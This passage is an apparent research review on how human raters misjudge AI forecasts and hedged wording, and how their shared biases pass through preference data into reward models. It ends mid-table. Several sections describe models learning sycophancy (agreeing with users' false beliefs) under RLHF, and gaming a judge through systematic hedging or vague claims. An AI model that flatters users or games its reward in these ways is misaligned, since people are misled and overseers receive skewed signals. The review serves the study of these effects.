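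The radiologists may also have shown the pattern from the age task. When the AI's prediction was fairly certain, they moved further from extreme beliefs that it contradicted than from moderate ones. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, partly because a contradiction is harder to define when the advice is a probability.

### Judging an AI by its record

A rater who has seen a model's earlier forecasts must decide what to infer from them about the model. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people draw different conclusions from the same record depending on where they think it came from. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each listing eight outcomes as successes or failures, and decided for each record whether to count on the next attempt succeeding.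 One group believed the records came from AI models predicting share prices, another from people making the same predictions, and a third from dice.

The researchers compared each record with its mirror image, in which every success became a failure. A reaction of 1 would mean that someone always counted on success after a good record and never after a bad one. The average reaction was 0.608 for human forecasters, 0.560 for AI and 0.296 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test, so it is small at best. Advice labels may also matter little. Kovach and colleagues re-examined data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) and found that people revised in similar ways whether the same advice was labeled as human or AI.

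Herold and colleagues did not ask whether the reactions were correct, but a rough calculation suggests that people should have reacted strongly to the dice, which they did not. Participants knew that each dice record came from rolls against a fixed, unknown threshold. If thresholds from one to six were equally likely and a roll had to exceed the threshold to succeed, six successes in eight rolls would make another success about 70% likely, and two in eight would make it about 30% likely.

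Share prices are much harder to predict. Suppose half of forecasters are right 60% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. A forecaster who got six of eight predictions right then has a 57% chance of being right next time, and one who got two of eight right has a 53% chance. Under those assumptions, people reacted most strongly to the least informative records. Participants may have thought that forecasters differ far more in skill, which would justify a larger reaction. If they did not think so, the result supports the view that people revise too much when they judge a forecaster from a short record.

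The difficulty of past questions can also mislead people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems, and 222 others to make the same predictions about a random person. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, but which ones it solved was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants guessed its overall success rate well, at 80%, but expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones, as if it were a human student.

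As a result, they lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one. This is reasonable when judging a student, but not when judging a system whose errors don't depend on difficulty in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux count this as overinference. A rater might similarly lose confidence in a model's economic forecasts after one simple arithmetic mistake, even if the mistake is weak evidence about its forecasting.

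### Overconfident errors and how long people remember them

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to an AI whose wording has been misleading. Participants played a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. In each of 50 rounds, a player saw a question about an obscure capital city and Marvin's answer, with wording such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe". Players earned a point for accepting a correct answer, lost a point for accepting a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. The researchers scripted Marvin's answers, so the results describe the players and not models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

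In one version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. In another, Marvin gave five correct hedged answers. For the remaining 30 rounds, confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong.

| Marvin's early errors | Correct decisions in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

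Underconfidence hurt players more at first, but they recovered completely, while players who had seen overconfident errors did not. The players who had seen overconfident errors also began to accept more of the hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in a comparison group), although every hedged answer in their version was wrong.

Some caution after five confident errors is reasonable, but under this scoring it lowered players' expected scores. Even in the first 20 rounds, 66% of the confident answers were right, so accepting all of them would have gained an average of about a third of a point per answer. Players who kept rejecting confident answers had given either too much weight to the five errors or too little to the correct answers that followed, and we can't tell which from the scores. The samples were small, with 25 people per version, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth.

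Another 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer and received no feedback. They accepted nearly 90% of the confident answers and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones, which fits the confidence heuristic. They also accepted nearly 90% of the answers with plain openings such as "The answer is". A rater may therefore read an unhedged answer as confident, even if its author never claimed to be sure.

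People can also respond differently to the same degree of doubt depending on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the opening-words task with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants accepted 66% of confidently worded answers in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They accepted hedged answers more often in Japanese, where hedging is a common courtesy, than in English. Raters working in different languages could therefore grade translations of the same hedge differently.

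The word "overrely" in the title may be too strong for some of the models. In a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's confident English answers were wrong 11% of the time, so accepting two-thirds of such answers is hardly excessive. The word fits better for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the study, whose confident Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time.

### Predicting how someone else will revise

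When a model changes its forecast from 60% to 90%, a rater has to judge the change as well as the new figure. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it does not involve AI. About 600 people gave probabilities for factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair, then revised them after receiving a hint that was either 65% or 90% accurate. Later, one group saw another person's first answer, the hint and its accuracy, and predicted that person's revised answer. Participants could win a bonus for accurate predictions.

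People under-reacted when they revised their own beliefs (c = 0.46, d = 0.55). They expected others to be even less responsive (c = 0.43, d = 0.31). The table shows what those estimates imply when a hint supports what the person already believed.

| First belief | Accuracy of the hint | Bayes' rule | People's own revision | Revision expected of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 74% | 62% | 60% |
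| 60% | 90% | 93% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 65% | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 84% |

If raters treat the revision they expect as the proper one, they will think a model that correctly goes from 60% to 93% has overshot. In the last two rows, people expect someone who is 90% sure to become less sure after good news, which is the moderation effect again.

A third group predicted other people's average revised answer without seeing the hints. Under Bayes' rule, the source's accuracy should matter a great deal in this task. If Anne thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true and Bob thinks 20%, Anne should expect a source with 65% accuracy to bring Bob to 24% on average, and a source with 90% accuracy to bring him to 52%. Across pairs who disagreed by varying amounts, participants expected the less accurate source to close the gap by about 12 points and the more accurate one by about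 17. Accuracy made a substantial difference to their predictions only when the two people began more than 40 points apart.

Participants expected others to be even less willing to change their minds about political topics. For three politically charged statements, such as one about American spending on foreign aid, the weight they expected others to give their prior rose to 0.74, and the expected weight on new evidence fell to 0.30. Raters may therefore find it especially odd when a model makes a large, justified revision on a political question.

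These results suggest that people revise their beliefs too little and neglect base rates, and that both errors also appear when they predict what others believe. But Agranov and Detkova asked what others *would* believe, not what they should believe. A participant could expect someone to revise too little and still think better of that person for revising enough. Nobody has tested whether raters mark down a revision because it is larger than they would expect from a person.

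The experiment also suggests that large moves away from near-certainty are not unique to AI advice. People who were 100% sure of a statement dropped to 63% on average after a hint contradicted them.

### Taking advice and grading it

Someone taking advice uses the AI's answer as evidence to form an accurate belief, so giving it too little weight makes that belief somewhat less accurate. A rater instead judges the answer against their own belief, so the same mistake leads them to give a low grade to an answer that was better than theirs.

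The age task gives an idea of how often this could happen. Participants' first answers agreed with the AI in 62.5% of cases. Given how often the participants and the AI were each right, the AI must have been right in about 69% of the cases where they disagreed.

Raters normally read the AI's answer before they grade it, so they may have partly adopted it by then. In the age task, that would help the AI most with people who had been nearly certain it was wrong, since they moved furthest, and much less with people near 50%. But a rater who compares two answers may see conflicting advice, and none of these experiments tested that with two AI systems.

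People's opinions of a source can also differ from their use of it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* measured both people's trust in a forecasting system and their decisions, such as how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity when the system predicted rain. Calibration alone did not affect trust ratings or make decisions follow the forecasts more closely. Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the calibrated probabilities were then exaggerated, to offset people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. For example, if people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the system states 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. Trust ratings still did not change, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed the improvement.

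The exaggeration also creates a conflict between usefulness and accuracy. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 90% helps a person who will reduce it to 80%. But that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.17, worse than the 0.16 for an honest 80%, so a rater who grades for accuracy should prefer the honest figure.

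## How a rater's bias passes into preference data and the reward model

One wrong grade has little effect on a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. But when many raters err in the same direction, the model gives its highest score to the wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

### Random slips and shared errors

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, but every rater has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong button. A wins when a rater prefers it and clicks correctly (0.7 × 0.8) or prefers B and slips (0.3 × 0.2), which comes to 62%. If p is the careful rate and ε is the chance of a slip,

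observed rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The slips pull the rate towards 50%, and the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. But as long as ε is below a half, raters still choose the answer that careful raters prefer more than half the time. More data reduces the sampling error. With 100 comparisons, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere between 52% and 72%, but with 10,000 it will normally be within one percentage point of 62%.

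More data does not remove the flattening, but a developer who knows ε, the share of choices that are flipped, can reverse it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped choices. With ε at 20% and an observed rate of 62%, the corrected rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, or 70%. The method fails when ε is 50%, because the choices then contain no information.

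Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained them on data with a growing share of random labels and tested them on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three-quarters. It fell to 53.2% only when all the labels were random.

Shared error works differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a case where some condition affects a share f of the ratings and shifts the preference by δ:

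observed rate = p + fδ

If a fifth of the ratings shift by 15 percentage points toward one answer, an evenly matched pair splits 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12 instead of zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters worn down by distressing material may start to favour emotionally validating answers, but they have no measurements of this. The same algebra applies to any error that raters share, including a tendency to give evidence too little weight.

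The shift can survive even if the raters don't influence one another, because raters working alone can still lean the same way. If their errors are also correlated, they give the developer less information than the same number of independent raters would. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

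Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the rates at which raters chose each answer, if some set of scores can reproduce those rates. Otherwise, it converges to the closest match. The proof holds whatever produced the choices, so with more data the reward model gets closer to what raters chose, including any error they share.

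The chance of random error also varies in real data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. It also argues that errors are more common on ambiguous prompts. Forecasts may be especially prone to such errors, because if raters can barely tell which of two forecasts is more accurate, even a slight preference for confident wording can decide the comparison.

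### Three raters and one forecast

A hypothetical example shows how different kinds of rater would train a model to give different forecasts. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance of a rate cut, and cuts follow such evidence 90% of the time. Three raters, each of a different kind, train separate models. Suppose also that each rater is consistent, the reward model learns the rater's scores exactly, the AI can state any percentage, and training continues until the AI gives the forecast with the best score.

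The first rater interprets the evidence as the card players did, puts the chance at 83%, and prefers the forecast closest to that. The second waits for the bank's decision and applies the Brier score. The third also waits, but rewards confidence in the correct outcome, so the penalty is the distance between the forecast and what happened. The table gives each rater's average penalty; lower is better.

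| Forecast | Nearest to a felt 83% (squared distance) | Brier score after the outcome | Confidence on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.236 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 100% | 0.029 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The first rater teaches the model to say 83%, the second teaches it to say 90%, and the third teaches it to say 100%. If each rater also makes random errors, the developer needs more data to find the lowest figure in each column, but that figure stays in the same row.

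The first model will seem underconfident, since the events it calls 83% likely will happen 90% of the time. The third will give forecasts of 100% that are wrong one time in ten. Both will look well trained to a developer who checks them against the same rater's preferences.

The second result depends on the developer recording the Brier scores themselves. Suppose the rater only picks the forecast that scored better. The bank cuts rates nine times in ten, so the 100% forecast beats the 90% forecast in 90% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will rank it higher. The choices don't record how much better the winner scored. The 100% forecast gains only 0.01 when the bank cuts rates and loses 0.19 when it doesn't. A rater who applies a proper scoring rule perfectly can therefore still teach overconfidence if the data records only the winner.

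Some random error would help here, because a rater who often overlooks a difference of 0.01 but rarely one of 0.19 would give the worse misses more influence on the fitted scores.

### How training enlarges a small tilt

Suppose hedged answers win 45% of their comparisons with plain answers that are otherwise just as good. This bias is small, but it makes the fitted reward for plain answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The model can gain this reward on every answer by dropping the hedge, which is much easier than becoming more accurate.

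Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from where it started. Training that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the difference in reward between the two answers and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts by hedging half its answers, and the hedged and unhedged answers are otherwise the same.

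| Penalty strength λ | Change in the odds of a plain answer | Share of answers still hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.2 | × 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.1 | × 7.4 | 12% |
| 0.05 | × 55 | 2% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the model hedges as often as raters chose the hedged answer. With a weaker penalty, even a slight preference among raters for unhedged answers almost eliminates hedging. These values of λ are illustrative, and their effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

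Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same formula and test its central prediction on sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the endorsing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones.

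They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The experiment didn't involve hedging, but the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer that the reward model favours. It also implies that the effect is small when the starting model almost always does the same thing, because the answers to choose from then barely differ in that feature.

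Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user, or because they hold the false belief themselves and choose the answer that matches it. In the second case, they are like the first rater in the example, who grades by a personal estimate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also grades the answers.

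Their analysis also shows why an overall win rate can mislead. At low training pressure, the average gap in log odds matters instead, and it gives lopsided defeats extra weight. Suppose hedged answers win 56% of comparisons on 90% of questions but only 5% on the rest. They win 51% overall, yet the average log-odds gap is about 0.08 against them.

Grading can also be biased toward hedges, since a judge that mainly looks for false claims can reward a model for committing to nothing. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, penalizes systematic hedging that games the judge. Each caption is allowed some hedges without penalty, depending on its length. Each additional hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and five additional hedges cut it by 39%.

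### Hedges in older preference data

Zhou and colleagues also looked for bias in four public preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly less common in the chosen texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%.

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They didn't favor emphasis, since they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. This fits the confidence heuristic only if people take a plain statement as confident, as Marvin's players did.

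The datasets tilt only slightly against hedged texts. If they contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.12. This probably understates the gap, because pairs in which both texts hedge add equally to the chosen and rejected counts.

The reward model showed a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was just an opening such as "I think it's".

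| Opening | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between the plain and hedged scores means raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The datasets show no preference nearly that strong. But replies with no answer are unlike most of the model's training data, so these scores are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in ordinary answers.

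Zhou and colleagues also found that base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. A penalty on hedges would produce this pattern, although the models also differed in other ways.

This evidence is old, since the models and datasets all date from 2023 or earlier. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so it provides little evidence about human raters.

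### Are hedged answers simply worse?

Raters may reject hedged answers because the answers are wrong. If a model hedges when it doesn't know, its hedged answers will be worse, so a rater who ignored the wording would still reject more of them.

Zhou and colleagues' own tests show how large this effect could be. When they asked language models multiple-choice questions, the emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. A hypothetical rater might always recognise the right answer, ignore wording, and flip a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the two answers' errors are independent, this rater would choose the emphatic answer about 60% of the time. An unbiased rater could therefore produce a larger tilt than the one in the preference data.

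Given this calculation, the difference between 4.47% and 5.02% isn't enough by itself to show that raters dislike hedging. The calculation doesn't prove that raters are unbiased, though, because it applies accuracy figures from one set of answers to another.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, removes part of the problem. It analysed seven datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and estimated how each feature affected the win rate between answers of equal length.

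| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 |

In HH-RLHF, an answer with the uncertain or deflecting feature would win roughly 43% of comparisons against one without it, which corresponds to a reward about 0.28 lower. But the feature combines two different behaviors, deflecting a question and hedging an answer. The other datasets suggest that the setting matters. Reddit users rewarded definite advice, while PRISM's raters, who often discussed controversial subjects, marked down definite opinions.

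Movva and colleagues warn that these correlations may not show what caused the raters' choices. They add that a model can learn from a feature even if it didn't influence the raters. Confounding therefore weakens the evidence that raters are biased, but it does little to rule out bias in the reward model. If hedged answers lose because they are usually worse, the model may still learn to penalise hedging itself, and then mark down a good forecast that is hedged for sound reasons.

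### Newer reward models

To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter has to change only the hedge. *One Bias After Another* did this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on four question sets. As mentioned earlier, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) |
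|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 |

Zhou and colleagues tested the first model in the table. Its accuracy fell the least, but it was also much less accurate to begin with. On school mathematics problems, it did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. The newer models still have the problem. Skywork-Llama-8B led a major leaderboard at the time of the study, yet on multiple-choice mathematics it scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

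The reward models usually scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on one of the four question sets, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. A single fixed penalty for hedging is therefore unlikely, at least in that model.

These results are much better evidence of bias than the counts of hedges in older data, because answer quality can't explain them. But they concern reward models, not the people who supplied the data. They also come from tests of wording that makes the speaker sound unsure, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people dislike such wording more than a stated probability. A reward model might treat "There is a 60% chance of a cut" quite differently.

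None of these audits tested numerical forecasts. They make it plausible that a preference for confidence like the third rater's influences real reward models, but they provide no evidence about errors like the first rater's, who misreads the evidence and so trains the model toward a forecast of 83%.

### When reward models and people disagree

A reward model can also learn a preference that people don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, they compared four reward models' choices with the human majority's on 100 pairs of answers.

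A reward model's preferences can differ from people's, as they did for jargon. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which is about as close to 50% as the 45% in the hedging example. When the rewritten answers differed mainly in jargon, people chose the version with more of it only about 21% of the time, but the reward models chose it about 48% of the time. One possible explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so the reward models learned to value the jargon too. Reward models could learn to penalize hedges in the same way, from answers in which hedging accompanied ignorance.

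On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs and chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Three commercial language models used as judges also differed widely from people. The human judgments are weaker evidence here than for the other features. The questions were mostly about language-processing research and required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged the answers themselves, and they may have recognised which version was meant to be vague.

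Vagueness in this study means making many broad claims with little detail, which is different from hedging. "There is a 60% chance of a cut, but the evidence is thin" is hedged but quite specific. "Inflation, employment and global conditions will all influence the decision" contains no hedge, yet it gives almost no information about whether the bank will cut.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are harder to prove wrong. If a reward model penalises hedges and favours vagueness, a language model could get a higher reward by replacing its 60% forecast with a confident survey of the factors involved. The survey would have no Brier score because it gives no probability to compare with the bank's decision.

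## Training raters and designing the grading task

Preference data doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. This is the main argument for correcting errors while the rater is still forming a belief. A developer can train raters, hire people who already reason well, change the questions raters answer, or change what raters assume about the AI. Researchers have tried each of these, but mostly with people making their own estimates rather than grading someone else's forecasts.

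### A short course in probability

The best evidence on training comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers its first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a 45-minute course in probability, a similar course in imagining scenarios, or no course. The probability course taught people to look for a reference class (a set of similar cases that supplies a base rate), to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect.

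The table gives average Brier scores for people who forecast alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The researchers added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast of 50% scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

| Forecasters working alone | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no course | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability course | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
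| Year 2, no course | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The course lowered these scores by between 6% and 10%. Across all forecasters in the second year, the test statistic implies an effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. That is modest, but the course took only 45 minutes, and Mellers and colleagues found benefits in both tournament years, each lasting eight to ten months. Forecasters could reread the material whenever they liked, so this wasn't purely a test of memory. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy, which is encouraging for training raters who receive a flat fee.

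Trained forecasters had better calibration and better resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Training that only made forecasters more cautious could have improved their calibration, but not their resolution.

Still, the course closed only about a tenth to a fifth of the gap between untrained people working alone and the superforecasters, who also worked in teams and revised their forecasts far more often. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals do, so a newly trained rater will usually forecast less well than the AI. The stronger reason to train raters is to remove errors that they share. The tournament didn't estimate c or d, so we can't tell from it whether the course removed shared errors, or which part of the course helped. Practice alone may have some of the same effect, as it did in the card experiment.

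### Hiring people who reason well

A developer could instead choose raters by their forecasting record. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report that skill was "surprisingly consistent" over two years among 743 tournament forecasters, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted skill.

Good forecasters also do better on textbook problems in belief revision, but not as well as one might expect. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave five such problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. The last three columns show how many people came within one percentage point of the correct answer.

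| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookie jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Mammogram | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Die and urns | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |

The last problem most resembles grading a forecast with a low base rate. Sue rolls a die and draws a ball from urn A if it shows a one, and from urn B otherwise. Two-thirds of the balls in urn A and one-third of the balls in urn B are black. She draws a black ball. The prior odds of urn A are 1 to 5 and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 5, a probability of 29%. Two-thirds of the superforecasters got it wrong.

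The standard was strict, since someone who answered 33% would count as wrong but would still pick the better of most pairs of forecasts. But superforecasters who missed a problem were generally about as far off as others who missed it. Selecting superforecasters raised the share of people who applied Bayes' rule but did little to reduce the size of the errors among the rest, so a developer who cares about this error should test raters for it directly.

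Selecting raters may help more with hedges. In the same surveys, people read statements such as "It is likely that X will happen" and gave the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could plausibly have meant. In the second survey, "likely" covered 33 percentage points for the average superforecaster and 46 for the average undergraduate. A rater with a 46-point range will accept "a cut is likely" for forecasts that should be worded quite differently.

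Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters who had worked together in elite teams with regular forecasters who had worked alone and received no training in probability, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the groups is talent. Only about half of the forecasters they invited completed the second survey.

### Asking about every possible outcome

People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer usually make it too narrow, an error called overprecision. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) instead divided all the possible answers into ranges and had people give each range a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They then worked out a 90% interval from those probabilities and compared it with the intervals people gave directly.

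| Quantity estimated | Direct intervals that contained the answer | Intervals built from probabilities that did |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature in a month's time | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature in a month's time | 29% | 74% |
| Year in which a US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

The new intervals were no better centred on the answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the new task later gave wider direct intervals (21 years on average, against 16), which suggested that the task had changed how they thought.

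Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected a simpler cause, that people facing a row of sliders may put a little probability on each one just because it is there, which widens the interval without changing any belief. In two of their studies, one group ticked the ranges they thought possible before assigning probabilities, and more than 60% of that group then assigned some probability to ranges they hadn't ticked.

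To avoid the problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence the same way. People made a best guess, some also assigned probabilities to every range, and all said how likely their guess was to be right or nearly right. Across ten preregistered studies, assigning the probabilities usually made people *more* confident. In one study of 583 American football fans, it raised confidence by about four percentage points compared with a group who only guessed. The fans were already overconfident, putting the chance of a close guess at about 60% when only 38% were close. Hu and Simmons also couldn't reproduce the carry-over to later intervals.

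The second set of studies is the better guide for grading, because a rater should be ready to doubt their own estimate when a good AI forecast contradicts it. In the age-guessing task, people who were surer of their first answers gave the AI less weight. A developer who needs an interval may still get a more useful one from the ranges. Merely ticking the possible ranges lowered confidence ratings slightly in one study and had no clear effect in two others, so for a question such as how many times the bank will cut rates this year, ticking the possible numbers looks safer than filling in a whole distribution. For a yes-or-no question the issue doesn't arise, because a single probability already covers both outcomes.

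### What raters assume about the AI

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that raters judge an AI's actions by imagining how it will behave after training. Their preference formula has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry model, but it scores each action by how well things would go if the imagined AI took over from there. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car steers perfectly and worse if it drifts, so a rater who misjudges how well the car will steer can prefer the wrong road.

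One experiment tested how a rater's mistaken beliefs about an AI affect its training, using a simulated grid with a cliff where the AI sometimes moved at random. When the AI never moved at random, a simulated rater who knew this trained it to an average return of 7.9, while one who assumed 30% random moves trained it to only 1.7. When half its moves were random, the accurate rater still did better than one who assumed none were (−7.4 against −8.5). But when 10% were random, the rater who assumed none were got a better result than the accurate rater.

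In the experiment with people, one group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident about. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs about the AI affect preferences, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

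A rater who thinks a model is usually overconfident might choose its 60% forecast over its 90% one for the same reason. Statistics about accuracy hardly changed people's behaviour in the age task, but those participants had already guessed the AI's accuracy fairly well. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current model behaves. For forecasts, that could mean showing a random sample of resolved ones, although ten or so would be weak evidence of calibration. The effect may also be smaller for forecasts, because the model has nothing left to do after giving one, whereas a car on a cliff road still has to steer.

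A developer can also tell raters what rule to follow. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people in a particular model of preference brought their choices closer to it. Changing the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some preference models in some settings. These tasks involved sequences of actions, whereas most RLHF for language models involves single answers, for which the preference models barely differ. For forecasts, the rule could be "choose the answer closer to your own probability". That might make raters less likely to favor confident answers, but it would not correct a rater's own probability if that was wrong.

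### Checking raters as they work

Raters' grading may still drift after training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for drift caused by stress. It relies on indirect signs because developers rarely record how raters feel. These signs include how long a rater has been working, how many recent prompts were distressing, and whether choices shift suddenly when the grading rules change. If choices stay stable once the auditor allows for topic, model version and rules, there is less support for the hypothesis that stress is causing drift.

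Outsiders seldom have such records, so another part of the audit examines AI models' answers to 200 prompts, split evenly among trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety cases. The auditor measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot, which has no results yet, would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3. It could show only that the measures work, not that stress caused any difference.

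New judgments from the same raters wouldn't reveal an error they share, so an audit of how they revise their beliefs needs questions with known answers, mixed in with their ordinary work.

One such question can't show which error a rater is making. Suppose the prior is 20%, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a rater answers 67% instead of the correct 50%. The rater may have neglected the base rate (d = 0.5, c = 1) or overrated the evidence (d = 1, c = 1.5). A second question with an even prior separates the two, because a rater who neglects the base rate would answer 80% and one who overrates the evidence would answer 89%. With enough pairs spread over a shift, a developer could estimate both exponents hour by hour, though no one appears to have tried this with raters.

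### A protocol for grading forecasts

The evidence suggests a sequence of five steps. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and most of the support for individual steps comes from other tasks.

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
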